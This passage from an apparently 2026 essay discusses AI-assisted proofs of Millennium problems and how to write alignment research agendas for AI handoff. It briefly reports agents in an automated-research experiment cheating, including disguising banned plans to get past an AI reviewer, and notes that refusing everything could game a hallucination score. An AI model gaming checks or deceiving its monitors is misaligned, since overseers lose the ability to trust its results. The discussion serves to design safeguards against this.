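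| Jacobian conjecture | An exact statement | A mathematician suggested the problem | A counterexample |

These are the closest cases so far to the handoff Nesov described. They support his argument only where the unfinished work helped.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, with velocity *u*, pressure *p* (divided by the density), viscosity ν and an outside force *f*, they are

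∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*  and  ∇·*u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the pressure, friction and outside force acting on it. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. Without the friction term, these become the Euler equations.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements wins the prize. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force never blows up, while C and D are that some flow with a smooth outside force does.

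Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the human work behind the answer. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a blow-up of the Euler equations inside a cylinder, and most of the field then followed their approach. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, were outliers in the area. Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which used no computers.

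Their method builds a flow in layers. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains it, each layer adds a small, fine ripple to the existing flow, and that flow makes the ripple grow exponentially. The ripple barely affects the flow beneath it until it dominates, and then it amplifies an even finer ripple. If the first layer takes half a second to grow, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, infinitely many layers fit into one second. If each layer also makes the fluid ten times faster, the speed exceeds any limit before that second is over.

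The trouble was the outside force. Each layer needs a smooth push, but infinitely many smooth pushes can add up to a rough one. In a simplified version, suppose the *n*th push is a ripple with frequency 10ⁿ and height 10⁻²ⁿ. Taking a derivative multiplies its size by about 10ⁿ, so the *k*th derivative has a size of about

10⁻²ⁿ × 10ᵏⁿ = 10⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ⁿ

The pushes shrink as *n* grows, and so do their slopes (*k* = 1), but their third derivatives get ten times larger with every layer. For the force to be smooth, every derivative must stay finite, so the heights must shrink faster than any fixed power of the frequency. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force.

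Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, collaborated privately to extend this programme, using language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow for most of a year. By 22 August 2026 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first version a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. They announced the result on 7 September, earlier than they had planned. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, presents the result as building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the earlier work.

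OpenAI announced a solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem about twelve hours later. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents got versions A and B of Navier–Stokes, and others got C and D. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier question and, after about 50 hours, found a blow-up of the Euler equations with no outside force.

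Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings and share them. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents proved C and D. So people chose the problem, noticed when it had become promising and kept the agents from all trying the same thing. In Anthropic's April experiment, vague directions also kept the agents from all trying the same thing.

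### The dispute over influence

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then raced to solve the full problem with their method. Very few people were trying to use a smooth force, so he took OpenAI's use of one as a warning sign. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer, but he stressed that he didn't know whether anyone had used the data and wasn't accusing anyone.

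OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified user data had contributed to its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

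People also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the approaches "appear to be different". OpenAI's work on the forced version isn't by itself evidence of a leak, since the official problem statement includes that version and OpenAI says it tried all four. Outsiders can't check what the company's staff knew or what went into its training data.

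This matters less to Nesov's argument than to the question of credit. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The two had spent years on an approach that most of their field ignored, and it got both teams most of the way to their results. By contrast, the alignment researchers in Anthropic's August experiment contributed ideas that the agents could easily have had themselves.

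The agents might still have managed without the programme. Their Euler proof, if Bubeck is right about it, is some evidence that they could find another route to a similar result. Nobody tested the same agents on the problem without the programme's papers, so we can't tell how much time the papers saved.

### What a proof checker can't check

All these teams used Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But someone must still check that the theorem means what people think it means.

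Subtraction makes it easy to state the wrong theorem in Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 is 0 and (2 − 5) + 5 is 5. Someone who declares *a*, *b* and *c* as natural numbers and asks for a proof about "*a* − *b* + *c*" may get a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend. Such mistakes are much harder to see in a long statement with dozens of definitions.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any AI-written Lean proof:

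1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, as opposed to one with altered definitions?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three. The first takes people who know the subject.

A team that publishes a written proof alongside a formal one also has to make sure the two match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined cases in which an AI translates an ordinary proof into Lean. They show that OpenAI's formal proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation in general is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

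This doesn't refute the theorem, because a formal proof of the right statement is enough on its own. But the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Any person or AI extending the proof will start from the written version, and an error there could mislead them.

### A theorem that was a bit too weak

Yang–Mills theories describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists calculate with them using approximations and shortcuts, but for decades nobody could prove that an exact quantum version exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that mathematical physicists had written down axioms for such theories and proved that simpler theories satisfy them, and that a few people had got further. The problem was prestigious but looked too hard to build a career on.

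In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. It sent the material to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee of five physicists to examine it. Proving existence is only the first step of the Millennium problem, which also asks for proof of a "mass gap", a minimum amount of energy above that of empty space that anything the theory produces must have.

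In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. A theorem saying only that some theory satisfies the usual axioms would have a similar problem. It would be true but nearly worthless here, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

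For this problem, the committee thought the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Three weeks earlier, Michael Douglas and colleagues had described their work as checking that the definitions matched the standard ones and that the formal proof agreed with the informal account. No committee member had solved the problem, but 4gravitons notes that Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories consistent and that Douglas had tracked progress on this one for twenty years. Their experience let them recognise when a result fell just short of a solution and say what was missing. Unfinished human research can therefore help even if the AI never uses it, because the people who did it know what a solution must establish.

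The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on, but didn't name that work in its statement. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who were attempting the same problem with AI, had struggled through an induction by Tadeusz Bałaban, a mathematical physicist who worked on constructing Yang–Mills theory in the 1980s. The committee doesn't say whether OpenAI's proof also relies on this induction. OpenAI has published little beyond a rough timeline, so it is unclear how much its staff guided the system.

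Leaving out such credit is unjust, and it also causes practical problems. If researchers don't know which papers an AI used, they can't trace a doubtful assumption back to its source, and they will find it hard to learn whether writing down unfinished work made any difference.

### How Alpöge guided the search on Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

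which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself makes no sense. It says that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part ½. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. With π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) for a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln(*x*) / 8π  for *x* ≥ 2,657

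where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159…. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it extended earlier human results on a related question. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with little human input beyond encouragement. In November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof.

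Stepanov's method, from which the new argument descends, settles a similar question about the number of points on a curve. Suppose a polynomial of degree *D* vanishes at each of *N* points "to order *m*", meaning that it and its first *m* − 1 derivatives are all zero there. Since a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counted with their orders,

*m* × *N* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish to order 10 at no more than 100 points, and the higher the order, the lower this limit. The method had no obvious equivalent for the ordinary primes, because it would need something like the derivative of a whole number.

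In October OpenAI released an argument that ruled out "Siegel zeros", one way in which a more general form of the hypothesis might have failed. It received so much attention that Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed using AI to explore and understand such arguments. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the high orders of vanishing, and he steered Claude towards restoring them. They came to use "theta lifts", which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates a further order of vanishing.

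*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to chain the lifts together and let the chain grow like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. A sum up to a million would take a chain of about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge's announcement gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, and he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

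Claude failed in August with encouragement and succeeded in the autumn with expert direction from Alpöge. The comparison wasn't controlled, so Alpöge's direction may not explain the difference. The October argument didn't exist in August, and the model and the computing power may have changed too. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge is perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models.

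The case fits Nesov's premise that pointing an AI at a problem takes understanding. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he saw a connection he could use. But he also spent weeks responding to what Claude found. An author who leaves the field would have to write many such responses into the agenda in advance, or someone else would have to supply them.

### Seventeen million lines and no explanation

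Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments. Claude had also written an ordinary version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to post. He hadn't mastered large parts of the argument himself.

The code nevertheless passed all four of Buzzard's tests within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched the library's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Some of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

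Understanding the proof has taken longer. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked this version too, and has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up.

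*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the arithmetic bound that the derivation relies on. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and locates nearly all the difficulty in one estimate. So by early December people had written readable accounts of the easier part, but the hard part was still mostly in the code. Rubinstein's draft resembles an unfinished research agenda, except that the answer came first and people are now working out the reasons.

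Brian Conrad, another number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, comparing Alpöge to someone who found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. Persiflage seems right about a theorem that Lean has checked, since withholding it would have helped nobody. Conrad's objection makes much more sense for research that has no checker, where the author's understanding may be the main protection against error.

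In early September, while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might spoil it as a source of further advances. He pointed out that engineers already know well how simulated fluids behave, so the answer would change little in practice. Much of the problem's value was in the ideas people would have to develop to solve it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu's proof of an Euler blow-up without a force comes first, since people can read it, and the Riemann proof comes last.

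An answer that people haven't digested would be useful for some alignment problems but not others. If an AI proved that a certain program can never send data outside its sandbox, developers could rely on the proof without reading 17 million lines, as long as they understood the theorem's statement. But an undigested answer can't provide deconfusion, because the whole purpose of deconfusion is to give people clearer concepts.

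### Results that needed little more than a question

Some of AI's successes seem to have had no human programme behind them. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. An example is

F(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

Another polynomial map can undo this map, F, by subtracting *y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. For F it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

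Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a counterexample that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 and announced on 19 July 2026. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by calculation. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one can check that the answer is correct but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

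OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers results on ten long-standing problems, which together would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices. In October OpenAI released another 377 results. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, most came from a single prompt. The models had presumably learned from earlier papers on these subjects, but nobody had to write a programme for them. This is the best evidence in mathematics against Nesov's argument, because a model may need no agenda beyond the problem statement when the problem is well-posed and within its reach.

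However, the results can be hard to build on. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher discusses one of the ten proofs, about games whose players share quantum states. The researcher asks whether a broader theory would have made the proof's approach the obvious one, and what else the techniques could prove. The researcher could not answer either question and found an hour of questioning ChatGPT frustrating.

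Another of the ten results raised the known minimum size of formulas for the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign. The new minimum for an *n* × *n* table of variables is of order *n*⁴/log *n*. In November, AI systems proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which implies that the true size grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Since the early 2000s, people had tried to prove this conjecture through geometric complexity theory, which recasts it as the question of whether one geometric object lies inside another. If the AI proofs draw on that programme, they resemble the Navier–Stokes case. Otherwise, they did not need the decades of human preparation.

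People still supplied all of these questions. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines are "abysmal" at coming up with their own, which turn out to be boring, obviously true or obviously false. Models improve quickly, so this may already be out of date, but it is consistent with how badly most of them judged safety proposals in August. Alignment has far fewer questions that, like Keller's or Riemann's, are ready for an AI to answer.

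### What is different about alignment

Josh Snider argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) that the Riemann proof improves the chances of automating safety research. Claude worked on a superhuman research problem for weeks, with little supervision and without causing trouble. Snider suggests that if it can get through 175,000 files of Lean, it might also get through the billions of features inside a neural network. A commenter called Random Developer replied that this assumes alignment can hold up against a superintelligence, which may be impossible, and that if an AI told people so, they might respond by telling it to try harder.

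Snider has a point about persistence, but the proof is weaker evidence about whether to trust an AI's work. Nobody had to believe that Claude was honest or careful about the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel would have rejected an invalid proof. If an AI produces a theory of what agents should believe about actions they won't take, there is no such test of whether its definitions are right.

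The Yang–Mills case is the most useful here because it required both a checker and expert judgement. But the committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with standard ones that physicists and mathematicians had worked out over decades, while much of agent foundations has no standard definitions yet.

Reports of success also give a flattering picture. OpenAI's agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems in its September effort, of which 2.7 million went into solving Navier–Stokes. The other 2.2 million include work on the Euler proof and on Millennium problems for which the company announced no solution that day. The count of 650 failed ideas from August is unusual. Laboratories rarely publish such figures, so one can't tell how often an AI takes up a human programme and makes no progress.

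In mathematics a failed attempt is usually obvious because it produces no checked proof. An AI could work on an alignment agenda for just as long, fail and still produce a persuasive paper. The lesson from Yang–Mills is to specify in advance, as fully as possible, the conditions an answer must satisfy, and to have people who can tell when those conditions are too weak.

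## What makes an agenda legible, with a worked example

Stating in advance what an answer must satisfy helps only readers who can understand the criteria. An agenda is legible to a reader if that reader can use it to understand the problem, how far the work has got and what would count as progress. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) called legibility "a two-place word", because a text is legible to particular readers, so an author has to decide which readers to write for.

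### Three readers

An agenda written for a handoff needs to suit the AI that continues the work, the person who oversees it, and whoever decides whether to allocate computing power to it.

The AI may know far more mathematics than the author, but it wasn't there when the author and a few colleagues worked out what they meant. It may not remember its own earlier work either. In the August experiment on alignment failures, Chen and colleagues began every attempt in a fresh session, and the agent read a memory file to learn what it had already tried. If an agenda leaves something out, an AI like this has to guess it again in each new session.

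The overseer has to decide whether the AI's result answers the question. John Wentworth described this job in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after several people asked him about problems suitable for a prize. He expected a judge to spend much of the time explaining to entrants that they had solved a different problem. He was willing in principle to judge, but only if somebody else filtered the entries once there were more than about four, a number that automated researchers could submit in a morning.

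The person who controls the computing power may know little about the subject and have a dozen other requests to read. Even the experienced researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* had only about ten minutes for each. Whoever allocates the computing power needs to know why the question matters, roughly how much an attempt will use and when it will stop.

A text that suits one of these readers can fail another. "Find out whether capable AI systems are agents on the inside" might persuade someone to fund the work, but it would be a terrible instruction for the AI. Three pages of definitions might direct the AI well, but the funder might stop reading on the first page. The obvious compromise is to open with a short summary for the funder, then give as much detail as the other two readers need.

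### Formal, easy, popular and correct

A formal text isn't necessarily legible. A proof checker can verify the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, but almost nobody can understand them. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) gave every part of his problem a symbol, then pointed out that the result was "still not a conjecture" because he hadn't defined most of the symbols. Nobody can prove anything from such a text yet, but a reader can see exactly what is missing.

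A legible problem can also be extremely hard. Mathematicians have known for decades what a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would look like, but they haven't been able to produce one. An easy problem can be illegible, such as a trivial repair to undocumented code that only the colleague who wrote it understands.

Popular results are sometimes widely misread. The good regulator theorem of 1970, for example, is reputed to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must act deterministically. An agent can do that without modelling anything, for instance by always pressing the same button.

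Finally, a claim can be legible even if it is false. Kosoy's conjecture about inferring goals from behaviour was wrong, and a reader could find the mistake because she had stated it clearly.

### The parts of a handoff document

Unfinished agendas vary a great deal in content, but one meant for a handoff should have seven parts. The evidence for some of these parts is much better than for others.

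| Part | What readers need from it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The question and why it matters | A way to tell whether a changed question is still worth answering | Fairly good: agents with a badly chosen benchmark did nearly useless work |
| Definitions | The intended meaning of each important word | Indirect: OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was slightly too weak |
| What is established | Results to build on, and their limits | Weak: single runs with and without a literature survey |
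| What failed, and why | Dead ends, and whether a change might reopen them | Weak: notes from developing the April experiment |
| What would count as progress | Criteria that nobody can adjust afterwards | Indirect: the method papers in the August experiment |
| What would show the agenda is wrong | A result that should change people's minds | Judgement alone |
| When to abandon it | A limit on time or computing power | Judgement alone |

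Chen and colleagues included a warning in their agents' briefs about easy ways to appear successful, which most research agendas lack. In the brief on hallucination, they set the goal of a model that asserts only what its source supports. A model could achieve this by refusing every question, so they added that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim would not raise the score. Theoretical agendas need a similar list of answers that look right but are wrong.

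The same experiment shows how to set the criteria for progress before anyone knows the results. Across all their runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining the reasons for its method, the training objective, the data and the settings, with at least five references and no results. The system then froze the text and published it alongside the score, so an agent whose method failed at its stated purpose but improved something else couldn't later present that improvement as its original goal.

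One AI monitor checked the agent's code against the rules of the experiment. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the work. If the agent then edited its code, it needed approval again.

These are sensible precautions, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the agents without them, so nobody knows how much they helped. Agents still tried to cheat. In 8 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewer would accept it. None of those attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard.

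The case for recording failures comes from the April experiment. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that didn't, so other people waste time on them. Automated researchers record their failed attempts by default. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs as a searchable record and as training data for later agents.

The cause of a failure can matter more than the score, because it can determine whether to drop an approach or fix it. Suppose a new training method leaves the student model worse than its teacher. A search program that uses only the score will probably drop the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log might find that the updates to the network were too large, correct a setting and get a strong result from the same idea. Demski and Garrabrant's security guard example is similarly useful because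 it shows why random actions teach an agent the wrong lesson, which lets a reader check whether a new proposal avoids the problem.

An author should also keep failed attempts in the same file as everything else, so that readers come across them without searching. The April agents overlooked findings that they had to search for, even with a tool more flexible than keyword search.

In the August experiment, agents worked for 48 hours or until their scores levelled off. Theoretical work has no such score, so an AI could keep proving correct but useless theorems until its computing budget ran out. The agenda's author has to choose a limit by judgement, preferably before becoming attached to the results.

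### Eleven words about agents

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, wants to reduce researchers' confusion about AI and formalize arguments about its dangers, according to its *Our research agenda*. One problem it studies is a conjecture that nobody has yet made precise. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states the conjecture as "if a system has agent-like behavior, it probably has agent-like structure".

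Agent-like behaviour means steering the world towards particular outcomes, while agent-like structure means having internal parts that model the world and search for plans. The page links to Altair's much longer account, so Dovetail doesn't expect anyone to work from this sentence alone. An AI that found the sentence through a keyword search might do so, and it could go wrong in several ways.

The most tempting mistake is to prove something about behaviour. An AI looking for related work would soon find *General agents contain world models*, whose title sounds like half the answer. The theorem is about an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals almost as well as possible. Suppose that opening a certain door leads to a blue room 30% of the time. Somebody offers the agent a goal with two ways to succeed:

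- press button A, then open the door 100 times and find the blue room at most *k* times
- press button B, then open the door 100 times and find the blue room more than *k* times

A capable agent will press B if *k* is 10 and A if *k* is 50, switching at around 30. An observer can work out the 30% from which button the agent chooses at each *k*, without looking inside the agent. The largest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the goals, so making the goals a hundred times longer cuts it to about a tenth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), written at Dovetail, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see their whole environment.

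If the agent were replaced with an enormous look-up table of what it would do in every situation, the table would press the same buttons and the observer would recover the same 30%. But the table contains no part that searches for plans and no separate model of the world. Wentworth gives results like this no credit, because he wants to know what is inside the system. An AI that hadn't read his essay could easily prove a stronger version of the theorem and report that the agent structure problem was half solved.

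An AI could just as easily "disprove" the conjecture. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Wentworth expects people to model the agent and its environment as arbitrary programs, apply this theorem and declare the conjecture false. He wouldn't be persuaded, because real environments aren't arbitrary. For example, information in them travels at a finite speed. He would accept a proof in any one mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but he wants a disproof to work in all such frameworks.

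Wentworth also uses "search" to mean a part of the system that accepts a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan for it. He warns that the word doesn't mean listing every action and evaluating the consequences. An AI that took it literally might look in a network for a list of options, find none and conclude that the network doesn't plan.

Other mistakes would make the conjecture true but empty. The simplest is to define agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only agent-like structures can produce. Altair points out a subtler one. He would like a theorem of the form

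struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

Here π is any program of length at most *n* whose performance after time *t* is within δ of the ideal. The function struct gives an ideal agent a score of 1 and perhaps gives a look-up table 0. Altair hopes that ε approaches 0 as programs run for longer and perform better. If ε is always 1, the inequality is trivially true for every program, because no score can be below 0.

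The length limit is meant to exclude look-up tables. If an agent observes one bit per step, there are 2³⁰ possible histories after 30 steps, so a table would need more than a billion rows. Any program under the limit must compress the table somehow, and the hope is that the compressed version looks like an agent.

Even people who know the field can leave out an important word. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a solution to the problem, but his description didn't say that the system must steer the world "robustly". Wentworth quoted the description in an essay meant to prevent misunderstandings, and noticed the omission only after writing it. One commenter on the essay described a program that takes over thousands of computers through a flaw in Linux but has no model of the world. Without the word "robustly", this program would look like a counterexample. Another commenter replied that it steers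 the world only until somebody fixes the flaw.

### The same problem, written for a handoff

A version for all three readers might look like this:

1. *Question and purpose.* Suppose a system reliably steers distant parts of the world towards a narrow range of outcomes, and does so in many environments. Does it usually contain separate parts that model the world and search for plans? If so, developers could infer from a model's performance how much of an agent it must be inside. If not, there may be capable systems that aren't agents and are less dangerous.
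2. *Definitions.* A search process accepts a goal from a broad range and returns a plan. A world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each exchanges information with the rest of the system only through these channels, apart from random noise. These definitions concern what is inside the system, and that must not change. The mathematical framework may change. There is no definition yet of a score for agent structure, and finding one is part of the work.
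3. *Established.* An observer can estimate how an environment works by questioning a capable agent, even if the agent acts partly at random or sees only part of the environment. A look-up table with the same behaviour would pass this test, so it doesn't answer the question.
4. *Failed, and why.* The good regulator theorem and the standard arguments that rational agents maximise utility concern only behaviour. Arguments from Rice's theorem assume unrealistically general environments. Selecting programs by performance alone lets look-up tables through, so limit the length of the programs as well. One objection has no answer yet: an algorithm can sample many models of the world, improve its plan a little using each of them, and never store a single model.
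5. *Progress.* Any of these would count: a definition of structure that separates planners from look-up tables without referring to behaviour; a theorem about a small class of environments with hidden information; a proof that the most efficient form of the algorithm in part 4 must separate modelling from planning. A definition that makes the conjecture true automatically does not count.
6. *Evidence against the agenda.* The conjecture is probably false if there is a family of short programs that perform well in realistic environments, continue to do so when details change, and have no separable parts. This would be as valuable as a proof.
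7. *When to stop.* Stop and report to a person after 5,000 hours of computing, or earlier if three quite different definitions of structure fail on the same example.

Parts 1 to 4 come mostly from Wentworth, Altair and Dovetail, and the unanswered objection comes from a comment on Wentworth's essay. Part 6 treats a disproof as being as interesting as a proof, as Altair and Dovetail both do. The numbers in part 7 are invented, and someone who knew the subject might well choose different ones. The funder can read only parts 1 and 7, while the overseer will mostly rely on parts 5 and 6.

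An AI given this version would very probably make fewer of the mistakes above, because the text explicitly rules out most of them. It is harder to predict whether the AI would do better research. The experiments in April and August are little help in predicting that, because their agents could correct a misunderstanding by looking at their scores.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai applies "legible" to safety problems rather than agendas, and he means legible to company leaders and policymakers. If they understand a problem, they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while that problem is obviously unsolved. If the problem is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot, they may go ahead anyway. He concludes that work on highly legible problems may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe, or may even make one more likely, because it brings deployment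 forward.

Suppose leaders are waiting to deploy an AI until researchers solve problem A, which will happen in 2029. They have never heard of problem B, which will take until 2032 to solve, so they deploy in 2029 with B unsolved. If extra effort solves A in 2027, they deploy two years earlier, and the people working on B lose those two years. But if somebody makes the leaders understand B, they wait until 2032. Wei Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

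The argument assumes that leaders will delay deployment. One commenter was sceptical, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Wei Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay deployment. That is a fair reply, but there may be few such problems. Another difficulty, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, is that people may have to solve a legible problem to learn how to solve a less legible one.

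If Wei Dai is right, automated research makes the situation worse. The August agents made quick progress on faults that already had public benchmarks, but a problem that people struggle to describe has no benchmark. AI may therefore be much quicker to remove leaders' reasons to wait than to deal with the problems they haven't noticed.

Wei Dai expects problems that are illegible to leaders to be illegible to many researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected. Arb Research's 2025 survey fits this pattern, since by its own description it mostly covers "legible work on legible problems". Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and relied on papers and blog posts, leaving out private documents and chat servers. An AI that learned about the field from public pages would see much the same selection.

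This is a good reason to write agendas for illegible problems before a handoff, but an agenda that only an AI can follow won't change what leaders wait for. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Wei Dai, 2025) lists problems that Dai has spent years trying to explain, such as the risk that power granted by AI will corrupt human values. He doubts that even a maximum effort could make them all clear to the people who matter, and hopes that future AI advisers might understand them. Many of the problems are philosophical, so that hope depends on AI becoming good at philosophy, which he thinks is another neglected problem.

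### What a clear version can lose

Making an agenda legible can change what it is about. In Altair's formal setting, an agent and an environment pass observations and actions between them. He notes that the agent is therefore not part of its world, a simplification he made partly to have any chance of progress. But agent foundations is about agents that are part of their world. An AI that received only the formal version could solve it completely without addressing how an agent can be part of its world, which is what made the original problem difficult.

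Publishing an agenda can also make a tentative idea look like a commitment. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair said he had hesitated to publish one because it might suggest that he planned to do exactly that work for a long time and expected results. An AI might make the same inference and treat a passing guess as a requirement.

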